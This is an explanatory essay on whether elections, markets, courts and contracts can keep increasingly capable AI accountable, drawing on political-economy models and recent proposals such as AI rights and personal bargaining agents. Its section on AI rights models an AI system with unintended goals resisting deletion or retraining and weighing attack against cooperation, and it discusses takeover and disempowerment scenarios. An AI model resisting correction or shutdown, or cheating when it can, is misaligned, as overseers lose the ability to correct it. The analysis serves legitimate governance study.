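# Can democracy, capitalism and contracts keep more capable AI within accountable institutions?

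## The claim and the institutions it relies on

Governments and large companies are far more powerful than the individuals they affect. People keep them in check through institutions. Elections can remove a government, competitors can take a company's customers, and courts can order either to pay damages. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether these institutions will keep working once the most powerful actors in a society are AI systems or the people who own them.

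One answer combines two claims. The first is that more intelligence helps people only when it works inside accountable institutions, meaning lasting sets of rules under which other people can make those in power explain themselves, and can correct and remove them. The second is that democracy, capitalism and contracts can keep providing such institutions as AI improves. A person can believe either claim without the other. The essay series The Intelligence Curse credits democracy and capitalism with more good than any other systems in history, but expects AI to weaken the incentives that made them work. Someone else might expect parliaments and markets to survive, but think that a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work) would benefit people without any outside check, provided its makers gave it the right aims.

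Several recent papers reject that last hope. *Institutional AI* (2026) starts from the premise that once AI systems can plan strategically, safety cannot depend on what goes on inside them. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that large human societies do not count on individual virtue, but rely on courtrooms, markets and bureaucracies whose roles outlast the people who fill them. But the claim requires these institutions to be accountable, since an efficient secret police is an institution too. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that institutions that make a group more capable do not necessarily direct it toward anything desirable.

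The fullest recent defence of the other half of the claim is *Liberalism Forever* (2026), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib. They argue that democratically governed markets remain the best system even for a far future full of advanced AI, though the institutions will need updating, "perhaps radically".

### How each institution restrains a powerful actor

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) uses the economist Douglass North's definition of an institution as a "humanly devised constraint that structures human interaction". The definition covers laws, customs and the means of enforcing them. On this view, an institution changes the consequences of people's choices without changing what they want. Property law, for example, makes theft a worse option than trade without making anyone less greedy.

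Democracy constrains rulers mainly through the threat of removal. Goldstein and Salib note that voters only need to see that things are going badly and vote the government out; they do not have to recognise the best policy in advance. Elections also give rulers more to gain from spending money well. A king who depends on fifty nobles can give each of them an estate, but a president who depends on fifty million voters cannot, and will find it cheaper to keep their support with roads and schools that everyone can use.

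Courts and divided powers can block a ruler who oversteps between elections. The economist Roger Myerson (2008) uses a model of leaders competing for power to suggest why a strong leader would accept such limits. In the model, every leader is tempted to deny old supporters their reward once they are no longer needed. Supporters know this, so a leader whom nobody can judge recruits only limited support. The leader does better by organising supporters into a court that could remove the leader from power, because its members can then trust the leader's promises.

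Capitalism restrains firms through competition, prices, ownership and liability. A firm that fails its customers loses them to a rival, and its owners bear the loss. An owner who hoards a scarce material drives up its price, which increases the reward for inventing a substitute. But competition, prices and ownership alone do not protect people who are not customers. Suppose a factory's smoke does $1 million of damage a year to its neighbours, and a filter that would prevent it costs $300,000 a year. Competition discourages the owner from buying the filter, since a rival without one can sell more cheaply. If courts make the factory pay for the damage, the filter saves it $700,000 a year. Where one firm has grown so large that customers have no alternative, a government can break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

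Economists call someone who delegates a task a principal, and the person or system that carries it out an agent. The agent may have other aims, or know things the principal does not. A builder who has taken a deposit, for example, has a reason to disappear. A contract turns the promise to build into a duty that a third party, usually a court, will enforce, so that the builder loses more by walking away than by finishing the house. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, review research on enforcement without a state, by medieval merchant guilds and trading communities that held their members to private rules. They also criticize most economics for assuming a stable government that enforces property and contracts. That assumption obscures the fact that markets and contracts restrain the powerful largely because a state backs them, and that the state is itself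 the most powerful actor.

### Why rulers obey rules they could break

Fearon (2006) argues in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* that no outside party can enforce a contract that binds a ruler to hold elections. So rulers follow the rules either out of virtue, which few political theorists have been willing to rely on, or because something makes it in their interest.

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, the political scientist Barry Weingast (1997) argues that democracy is stable only when its limits are self-enforcing. A self-enforcing rule is one that even the strongest party keeps, because breaking it would leave that party worse off. The prospect of citizens acting together deters a ruler from breaking the rules, but Weingast argues that citizens find this hard to do. Much later work builds on his account.

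Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, models the difficulty with a sovereign who controls the government and two citizens, who can stand for two groups. The sovereign needs the support of at least one group to stay in power. To use invented numbers, suppose each group gets 8 a year, but loses 3 if the sovereign violates its rights and 1 if it resists. The sovereign violates group A's rights but not group B's. If A resists alone, it fails and ends the year with 4, whereas submitting would leave it with 5. If B joins in, the sovereign falls, A recovers its loss, and both groups end with 7. But B gets 8 if it doesn't resist, so it doesn't, and A, expecting this, submits.

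B may join A once it considers later years. Suppose that B's desertion ends all mutual defence, so the sovereign robs both groups every year from then on. By joining A, B loses 1 now but avoids losing 3 in each later year. If δ is the value of a gain next year relative to the same gain today, B should join when 3δ/(1 − δ) > 1. This holds whenever δ is above one quarter, which is not a demanding condition. A sovereign who expects both groups to resist will leave both alone, even without being virtuous.

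The bad outcome is also stable. A group that expects no help has no reason to resist, however patient it is, and groups with different interests often disagree about whether the ruler has done anything wrong. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) quotes a later article by Weingast and Sonia Mittal, which argues that a constitution helps citizens coordinate against transgressions by defining what counts as one. The standard example is England after 1688. Parliament deposed James II and then passed a Bill of Rights that set out what the crown could and could not do. According to PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* (2022), later kings came to believe that they had to respect those rights to keep the throne.

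Fearon asks why anyone bothers with elections if the threat of revolt is enough to keep a ruler honest. In his model, a ruler divides a fixed sum among many citizens, keeps the rest, and falls only if enough of them protest. Citizens can hold the ruler to a fair division when they all see the whole of it, but when each sees only their own share and small protests go unseen, the ruler keeps everything in every outcome of the model. Elections solve this problem in two ways. Because their date is fixed, everyone notices at the same moment if a ruler cancels one, and the result combines what millions of people know separately about how the government has treated them.

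A rival account places the restraint on rulers inside the government. Rulers rely on officials to torture prisoners or fire on crowds, and those officials might hold back. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) models an official who receives an illegal order. The punishment the official can expect for obeying depends on the chance that the ruler loses power, the chance that someone then calls the official to account, and the size of the penalty, which grows with how hard the official worked at the crime. Greece prosecuted soldiers and police for such crimes within two years of its return to democracy in 1974, while courts in Chile and Argentina began convicting hundreds of officials more than twenty years after their dictatorships ended. In the model, the harder other officials work for the ruler, the likelier the ruler is to survive, and the safer it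 is for each of them to obey. Eager obedience and widespread reluctance can therefore both sustain themselves, and a law that everybody knows may tip officials towards reluctance.

*The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* disagrees, arguing that constitutional rules often have no effect and that history suggests administrators, more than citizens at large, constrained rulers. Which group mattered more is hard to settle, but both accounts rest on the fact that a ruler cannot act alone.

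Democratic constitutions often fail. In *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) put the half-life of those adopted between 1789 and 2005 at sixteen years, so the long-lived ones are survivors from a group with many failures. Stable constitutions can also protect injustice. In *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015) argue that the property clause in the American Bill of Rights steadied the new republic by reassuring owners that government would not seize their property, which included slaves.

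### Five conditions

This research suggests five conditions under which institutions can restrain an actor stronger than any one person. The list is original to this report, and later sections check whether the conditions hold for AI.

1. Keeping the rules pays better than breaking them. The comparison is with the strongest party's outside option, which is what it would get if it left the bargain or broke it off. Limits on what a winner can do help here. In the summary of Weingast and Mittal's work in Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions*, people who have less to lose from their opponents' victory have less reason to fight it by force.

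2. People notice breaches and understand them. This is Fearon's problem of private information, and it gets worse with the capability gap, the difference in knowledge, speed and skill between those who oversee and those they oversee. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) warns that citizens under a vastly more capable authority may be unable to tell whether it treats them as equals, even if it does.

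3. Enforcers have power of their own. The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, failed here. Congress relied on the states to raise its money, and Mittal, Rakove and Weingast (2010), in *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences*, describe how it had no means of punishing a state that shirked.

4. Rulers depend on the ruled, for taxes and work as well as for soldiers and clerks. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers AI agents that produce and enforce law as well as obeying it. Every order that a machine carries out is one that no official can refuse.

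5. Rules change fast enough. Amending the Articles took the consent of every state, so when Congress asked for a 5 percent duty on imports, Rhode Island alone could effectively kill it. The security technologist Bruce Schneier thinks that modern democracies have a milder form of the same disease. Schneier (2023), in *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI*, describes them as eighteenth-century systems that cannot keep up with new technology, and whose loopholes the rich find and then use their power to keep open.

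Whether a ruler benefits from keeping the rules depends largely on the other four conditions. Rulers have little to lose by cheating if nobody can catch them, nobody can punish them, or they need nobody's help. Dependence on the ruled is the condition to watch, because laws can give a court more staff or a regulator more powers but cannot easily make a government need people whose work it no longer uses.

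### AI in late 2026, and four positions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts in the world, for instance by buying, writing code or negotiating. As of December 2026, these agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. The progress is uneven. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended tasks, and report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading agents produced in their first tests.

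People who accept most of these facts still divide into four camps. Reformers think democracy and markets can hold if people repair and update them in time. A second camp would bring AI agents under contracts, property and law, so that an agent with its own aims gains more by cooperating than by fighting. A third, more pessimistic camp thinks institutions serve ordinary people only while the powerful need those people. It fears gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any sudden takeover. The last camp expects a sharper break, in which a few people use AI to seize power, or people deliberately hand their decisions to AI and may be unable to take them back.

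## The case that existing institutions can hold if they are reformed

Reformers accept that AI may become extremely capable, but doubt that this alone would eliminate parliaments, courts and markets. Their argument that there is time for reform comes mainly from two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), whose *AI as Normal Technology* classes AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, and they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They describe a future with far more advanced AI than today's, but consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea.

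### Why capable AI might change society slowly

The argument begins by separating intelligence from power. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, which people have gained largely through tools. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar distinction in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), where he remarks that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin's power came from a party and a police force that carried out his orders. On this view, an AI system that reasons better than any minister still needs someone to give it funding, access to systems or formal approval.

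New AI methods also have to be turned into products that people use routinely. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with a law firm. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Each stage faces delays. Passing the bar exam is little evidence that a model can practise law, because lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. Some products improve only through use, which is one reason self-driving cars took decades.

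The slowest stage is usually the reorganisation of work. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compares it to the electrification of factories. Owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, a redesign that took a generation of managers and engineers to work out.

The harms and benefits of an AI system arise when someone uses it, so people can intervene at many points between the laboratory and the result. For instance, malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage doctors from handing diagnosis to a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, limits on what a system can access, and other forms of oversight to having a person approve every AI decision. They expect that such a reviewer would approve decisions without properly checking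 them, or that the firm employing one would lose out to a less careful rival. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it.

They therefore advise spreading AI widely and making society better at absorbing shocks, and they warn against confining the technology to a few trusted companies. If AI is a normal technology, such an emergency measure would concentrate power for no good reason. If they are right about the pace of change, legislators have decades to change the rules, and governments and firms will keep needing people's work.

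However, AI might itself remove these bottlenecks, the slow human or organisational steps that limit how much a faster technology achieves. Many of these steps are slow only because people carry them out. AI can write the code needed to fit it into a firm's old software, and staff who would need months to learn a new tool can learn faster with an agent that takes instructions like a new colleague. If AI takes over AI research, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, invention could speed up enormously.

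*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. Redesigning a model cannot give it a medical licence or make a drug's side effects appear sooner in a patient. But the guide concedes in a footnote that its whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan likewise defends the framework "unless and until" there is some such break with the past.

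Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is strongest where the law keeps people in control. Hospitals keep doctors in charge of diagnosis partly because patients can sue and regulators can withdraw a licence. A firm that faces neither risk will drop the human check as soon as doing so is profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor already expect the strictest form of oversight to fail under competition, and the lighter forms they prefer face the same pressure. Human control therefore depends on liability and regulation staying strong, and the dispute is over whether they will.

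Slow change can also end badly. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. When machines replaced physical labor in the Industrial Revolution, people moved to mental work, and the post asks what work they would move to next. Narayanan's answer is that people would supervise AI, but they would be needed for this only while they contribute something that another AI system cannot.

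### The theses of November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor now stress reform more than they did. In 2025 they wrote that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policy interventions. In November 2026, together with Rishi Bommasani, they wrote that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change", and announced a non-profit research group, STABL, to work on it. The two statements are compatible, since controlling a technology is a narrower task than adapting a society to it, but the emphasis has moved. Kapoor and colleagues set out four theses:

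1. Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits.
2. The speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in AI's capabilities will.
3. Institutions, meaning the established ways of organising knowledge, work and government, steady society in a turbulent period, but need serious reform to keep serving their purpose.
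4. Managing the risks takes many defences. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, is only one of them, and resilience is the most neglected.

These theses lead Kapoor and colleagues to disagree with two groups. The first expects superintelligence to remove every bottleneck. It includes many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's harshest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing the technology down. The second group treats today's professions and rules as fixed and wants AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, as an example of the harm this approach causes.

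On medicine, for example, Kapoor and colleagues differ from both the enthusiasts and the sceptics. Enthusiasts predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. Sceptics reply that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials, but also ask whether computer simulation could replace part of the testing and how regulators could work differently.

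It is difficult to reform an institution while relying on it for stability. A clinical trial is slow partly because some side effects take years to appear, and partly because hospitals, ethics boards and regulators handle the paperwork one after another. Society loses little by speeding up the paperwork, but a shorter follow-up removes the protection the trial exists to provide. Someone has to distinguish necessary delays from unnecessary ones in thousands of institutions, under pressure from firms that profit from faster approval. Even a reform that threatens no one's safety can stall. The 2025 guide mentions air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks.

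Other writers who want reform are less calm about it. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, extend Schneier's earlier complaint about outdated institutions to AI. They see gaps in political and economic systems as the main influence on how companies develop the technology, and ask whether people will recognise this in time. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell writes that Narayanan and Kapoor allow for sweeping social consequences but have few specific arguments about what those might be. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that resilience is useful because nobody can predict the shocks. Still, a legislature that wants to rewrite labour law or election rules needs some idea of what it is preparing for.

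### Markets and bureaucracies as older superhuman systems

People have some practice at living with systems that no individual can match. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, treats markets, bureaucracies and intelligent machines as three kinds of artificial intelligence in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022). He argues that they all handle more information than a human mind can, and do so by reducing reality to narrow inputs. A market reduces a bad harvest to a price, and a benefits office reduces an injured worker to the entries on a form. This makes them "remarkably smart and remarkably stupid". They are also opaque. Newspapers, for example, rarely agree on why share prices moved the day before.

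Danzig thinks AI systems that keep changing, and that work in situations nobody fully foresaw, need to be supervised more like junior officials than like machines. Engineers usually test a machine, certify it and then trust it. A junior official also passes tests, but then goes through probation, audits and promotion or dismissal over the rest of a career. Danzig also expects regulation to come after failures, as it did for markets and bureaucracies.

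The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research goes further and says superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports a talk in which Weyl gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because they can do things no person can do alone. Weyl says they depend on common knowledge, which means that people know something and know that the others know it too. In "The Emperor's New Clothes" everyone can see that the emperor is naked, but nothing happens until a child laughs in public. Citizens facing a ruler who breaks the rules have the same problem, as Weingast's model in the previous section showed.

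Weyl concludes that engineers make AI dangerous when they separate it from people, because it then lacks the feedback that keeps a system stable. He prefers tools that restore common knowledge. In a lecture summarised by the Columbia Data Science Institute, he described software in Taiwan that groups users by viewpoint and highlights posts that opposing groups agree with.

The comparison does show that people can restrain a system they cannot outthink. Regulators cannot predict the stock market, but they can require companies to publish their accounts. People can also use one such system to restrain another. In *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key*, the economist Brad DeLong quotes a passage on how modern societies "eke out freedom" by using bureaucracy to curb the market's excesses and democracy to hold the bureaucrats to account.

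But markets and bureaucracies depend on people, and people can refuse. Shoppers can walk out, workers can quit, and an official can lose a file on purpose or decline to sign a deportation order. Danzig notes that bureaucracies exist partly to keep human quirks out of decisions, and asks why they should use humans at all once machines do the job as well. One answer is that those quirks include a conscience. In Dragu and Polborn's model, reluctant officials stop a ruler's illegal orders. An agency staffed by AI agents could still decide every ordinary claim correctly, but it would resist an illegal order only if someone had built it to, and the ruler might be able to change that. Markets are losing human participants too. According to Danzig, machines initiated about three-quarters of American stock trades by 2022.

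Another difference is that the controls on markets and bureaucracies developed alongside them over centuries, and Danzig doubts that society will have as long to develop controls on AI. AI may also spread through society unevenly. *The Third Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay prompted by a dinner with Danzig, predicts that capital will adopt AI faster than the state does, which would weaken the state as a check on capital.

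In Danzig's history, markets and bureaucracies displaced feudal institutions, and he writes that machine intelligence now threatens markets and bureaucracies in the same way. He still expects markets, bureaucracies and machine intelligence to coexist, partly because bureaucracies are the most likely tools for controlling machines.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, also doubt that old categories fit AI. They argue that some AI systems have become separate centres of power, alongside people, states and enterprises, because these systems screen job applicants, decide on loans and direct the flow of information with little human involvement. For now, though, a bank chooses to let software decide on loans and can stop. Calling such software a separate centre of power will be more accurate if banks lose the staff who could take the work back.

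### Bargaining through personal agents

Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, wants to use AI to improve the institutions themselves. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025) starts from the economist Ronald Coase's work on harms that one person's activity imposes on others. According to Coase's theorem, if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the people involved will agree on the deal with the largest total gain, regardless of who held the right at the start. In practice, the cost of finding each other, agreeing on terms and enforcing them usually exceeds the gain, so governments impose general rules instead.

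Krier's remedy is to give every person an AI agent that would negotiate with other agents in a fraction of a second, using detailed information about its owner's preferences. For example, a child's asthma would raise the price of driving a diesel truck down the street, and the truck's agent would pay or choose another route.

Suppose a builder can save $30,000 by working through ten nights, and forty neighbours live within earshot. Thirty-eight of them would accept the noise for $300 each, and two families with newborn babies would want $3,000 each. The noise costs the neighbours $17,400 in total, so a deal could leave the two sides $12,600 better off. But if it costs $400 to find, persuade and sign up each neighbour, bargaining costs $16,000, which is more than the deal would gain, and no one negotiates. The city then either bans night work and loses the $12,600 gain, or permits it and leaves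 the neighbours uncompensated for $17,400 of lost sleep. If agents cut the cost of each negotiation to $1, the two sides keep nearly all of the gain. If the builder would save only $15,000, which is less than the neighbours would want, the agents find no deal and the builder doesn't work at night.

Every neighbour can block the deal, so any of them might demand $10,000 instead of $300. To prevent this, Krier suggests that they form a bargaining club. Each neighbour privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, and software turns the answers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the deal goes through, everyone receives the same amount, so neighbours can't raise their own payment by inflating their figure.

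If the club sets a single price that everybody accepts, the price must be high enough for the families with babies. The builder would then owe forty times $3,000, or $120,000, and the deal would fail. Paying each neighbour the sum they entered lowers the total to $17,400, but gives them a reason to enter a higher sum. Agents can remove the $16,000 of bargaining costs, but not this incentive to misstate one's price. Krier suggests two further safeguards: a charge in proportion to the price a resident names, and a duty on those who veto a deal to compensate the people who lose by it. Both would discourage bluffing, but they would also take away part of each resident's right to quiet. Because a resident who hopes to hold out has no reason to join a voluntary club with such rules, a public authority would probably have to impose them.

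The law must also assign the initial rights. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the builder pays them at least $17,400. If the builder has a right to make noise, the neighbours would have to offer more than $30,000 to stop the work, which is more than quiet is worth to them, so the work goes ahead and they get nothing. The building goes up equally fast either way, but the neighbours end up much poorer in the second case. Krier calls the assignment of rights a constitutional choice and leaves it to democratic politics. He also accepts that a poor farmer who needs cash may sell the right to clean air cheaply. He would therefore give each person an equal vote on matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, and he suggests public funding for poor people's agents, on the model of public defenders.

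Courts still have to enforce the deals, and the state has to forbid what no payment could make acceptable, such as the release of a pathogen. Krier acknowledges that nobody can enforce a bargain against the state, and hopes that public prices and automated audits will make theft by officials harder to hide. Those measures would help citizens notice a breach but would not help them punish it.

A reader commenting on the essay adds that some of the effort involved in bargaining is useful. When a job application takes an afternoon to write, an employer can infer that the applicant is interested, but AI has made it trivial to send out hundreds.

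The neighbours' agents may also serve the company that supplies them, and the builder may be a bigger customer of that company than the neighbours are. Krier relies on competition to keep agents loyal, arguing that users will abandon a disloyal one because switching will take almost no money or effort. But a neighbour who receives $300 cannot know that a more loyal agent would have got $500, and an agent that has spent years learning its owner's habits is hard to replace.

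### Better-informed voters and governments

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, applies a similar idea to politics and treats ownership as a central problem. In *Building Political Superintelligence* (Hall, 2026), he uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions see what is happening, understand trade-offs and contest power. He does not expect these tools to settle conflicts over values.

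Hall starts with information, citing Snyder and Strömberg's finding that where American newspapers covered politicians more intensively, voters knew more about their candidates and legislators worked harder. AI could do more than a newspaper by explaining a policy to each voter, and could help governments find problems and deliver services. AI delegates could also monitor representatives. Few people have time to follow a school board, but a delegate could attend every meeting, flag the decisions that affect its owner and claim benefits the owner never applied for.

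Hall's own experiments show that this is still far off. In Japan, AI models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they could read the party's website but little of the established press. When he gave agents repetitive work, they began to express the views of aggrieved Marxists more often, which would matter in a delegate meant to hold its owner's opinions. Other agents reproduced professional advice on shareholder votes quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording flipped their recommendations. A group of agents that he asked to govern themselves expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while getting almost nothing done.

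In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) put Hall's essay among visions that they think are more likely to mislead people than to guide them. Hall cites Condorcet, the Enlightenment thinker who credited printing with the spread of reason, and they mock this as a promise of a new Age of Reason without the guillotine. That is a little unfair, because Hall also recalls that printing brought riots and massacres that took roughly two centuries to work through, and that Condorcet wrote while hiding from the revolutionaries he had helped to empower.

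Hall is more worried about who controls the agents. He asks what an agent would do if its owner told it to file a complaint against the company whose model it runs on, since that company can change the agent's behaviour remotely at any time. Leading developers have published principles for their models, but Hall points out that each company writes, interprets and enforces its own principles and can rewrite them tomorrow. Models from other kinds of supplier are also vulnerable. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a study of software that would represent citizens' views on policy, finds that none of the ways of governing such models is immune to capture or manipulation.

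Hall proposes a duty of loyalty to the user, like the one a lawyer owes a client, with technical safeguards that would expose violations. He also suggests that a company could promise to accept outside reviewers with the power to halt its work if its rivals do the same. He admits that companies will give up power only if government threatens them, customers reward them or the public organises. None of these pressures is strong enough today, he says, but he thinks they could reinforce one another. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta and others.

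This proposal is partly circular. Governments would need expert, independent staff to enforce a duty of loyalty on AI companies, but Hall turns to AI partly because governments are too slow and rigid to keep up with those companies. The order of reform therefore matters. If a city lets AI agents vote on its budget before anyone can check whom the agents serve, the companies that supply them gain influence over the officials who are supposed to regulate those companies. Hall would begin with school boards and shareholder votes, where a failure does little damage.

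## The case for making AI agents subject to contracts, property and law

Krier and Hall assume that every AI agent works for somebody. Other writers plan for agents with aims nobody meant to give them, since developers cannot yet reliably choose the aims of the systems they train. Some of these writers would let such agents own property and sign contracts, while others would give them legal duties without rights. Both groups hope that an agent with unintended aims will do better by obeying the law than by fighting people.

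### Shared law before shared values

The economist Robin Hanson set out the idea in a blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, after a workshop where two dozen experts had mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson asks readers to imagine that they have to move abroad. Most would look for a country that pays for their skills, sells what they like at low prices and keeps thieves in check, and few would compare surveys of national values. Hanson thinks people should judge robots the same way, because if a robot gets what it wants mainly through trade, its neighbours need not care much what it wants.

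Once robots become vastly more capable, people will have few skills to sell. Hanson compares this period to retirement, when people live on what they own and need neighbours who respect property. The comparison works only if robots use the same law with people as among themselves. Under a shared law, a robot that helped seize human savings would weaken its own claim to its property. A related post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, recommends that people and robots live intermingled, so that many natural alliances include both.

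*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post by a sceptic whom Hanson partly persuaded, argues that a creature able to steal people's property will do so if it gains more from the theft, after any losses the theft brings, than from anything the owners might produce. Retirees produce nothing, so only the losses a thief would face protect them. In Hanson's world, other robots would have to impose those losses, defending owners they do not need because they fear being robbed next.

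### A game between people and AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, turn the idea into a formal model. It covers AI systems that have goals people did not choose, can anticipate others' actions, and are roughly as capable as humans, within a wide margin. It leaves out weaker systems because people can switch them off, and much stronger ones because they could overpower humanity regardless of the law. The model concerns only behaviour, so it applies whether or not the systems are conscious.

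Under present law, an AI agent is the property of the company that developed it. If the agent shares 40 percent of the company's goals, the company has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The agent could not pursue its current goals after being deleted or retrained, so it has good reason to resist, and the police and the army would take the company's side.

Each side in the model can attack the other or leave it alone. For people, attacking includes deleting or retraining the AI system. If both sides hold back, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. This is what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with a third of what they would have got by holding back.

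Threats of punishment do not help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted helps only in some cases. People would still make the system work for them, but they would have to leave it part of the 5,000. The system would get 1,000 by fighting back, so it would submit for anything above that. People would need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the system alone. A prize of 5,000 is enough to meet both conditions, but 3,999 is not. People would also gain by withdrawing the right later, and the system could foresee that.

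The two sides cannot solve the problem by signing a promise not to fight, because if one of them broke it, no court would survive to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary contracts instead. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. For this, it would need the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm it, rights that corporations already have. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce and leaves both sides better off.

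### When a bargain holds without a court

In Salib and Goldstein's example of a single sale, buyer and seller each get 3 if both are honest and 1 if they do not trade, but a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5. Parties who expect to trade again, however, may keep their promises even without a court.

Let *c* be what a party gets per period from keeping the bargain, *d* what it gets in the period when it breaks it, and *p* what it gets in each period after that. As in Weingast's model, δ is the value of a gain next period relative to the same gain now. Keeping the bargain forever is worth *c*/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth *d* now plus δ*p*/(1 − δ) later. Keeping it is at least as good when

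δ ≥ (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *p*), provided that *p* is below *c*.

| *c* | *d* | *p* | δ needed | The party's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | It gains a little by cheating and loses a good partner |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 | It can take much more by cheating |
| 3 | 5 | 2.8 | about 0.91 | It does almost as well without the partner |
| 3 | 5 | 3 or more | no value is enough | It does at least as well without the partner |

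Greater capability can raise *d*. An agent that can empty a customer's account has more to gain from cheating than one that can only keep a deposit. It must be more patient to stay honest, but a sufficiently patient agent still will. A rise in *p*, the party's outside option, is more dangerous. Once *p* reaches *c*, the party can cheat without any later loss, so patience no longer keeps it honest. The weight δ also depends on whether the party expects to continue operating. An agent that expects its developer to replace it next month has little reason to protect a long relationship.

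A court that catches a breach with probability *q* and imposes a fine *F* deters a single breach when *qF* ≥ *d* − *c*. In the first row of the table, cheating gains 2, so a court that catches half of all breaches must impose a fine of at least 4. In the second row, cheating gains 6, and the fine must be at least 12. If the agent hides its breaches well enough that the court catches only one in ten, the minimum fines rise to 20 and 60.

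The court's condition does not depend on *p*, so a court can restrain a party that no longer needs its partner. This is the strongest reason to want law as well as trade. But a court cannot take more than a party has, or anything at all from a party strong enough to ignore it.

The same arithmetic affects Salib and Goldstein's main result. They let each side choose between a single attack worth 5,000 and trade worth 3 a round. After 1,667 rounds trade has paid more than the attack, so both sides prefer peace. They leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. But with a discount factor of δ, an endless series of 3s is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is less than 5,000 unless δ is at least 0.9994. If a round lasts a day, this is easy to meet, because a party only has to value next year at about 80 percent of this year. If a round lasts a year, hardly anyone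 is patient enough. The result therefore requires a great deal of trade relative to what a war could win, and the gains from winning a war grow as people get richer.

Mutual attack is also a stable outcome, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. They would therefore grant the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, because giving up free labour is a sacrifice that shows good faith. They cite evidence that commerce reduces conflict between humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Hindu and Muslim traders had similar abilities and neither could easily do without the other, so these findings are weak evidence about what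 happens after *p* rises.

Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems rights to self-improvement, reproduction or broad privacy, since each could let a system gain power quickly or in secret. They would also attach duties to the rights that AI systems do get. A system might have to report how it uses computing power and get human oversight before improving itself. Penalties would depend on how far a breach moved the system towards being ungovernable, even if it had done no damage yet.

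### Agents trained to obey

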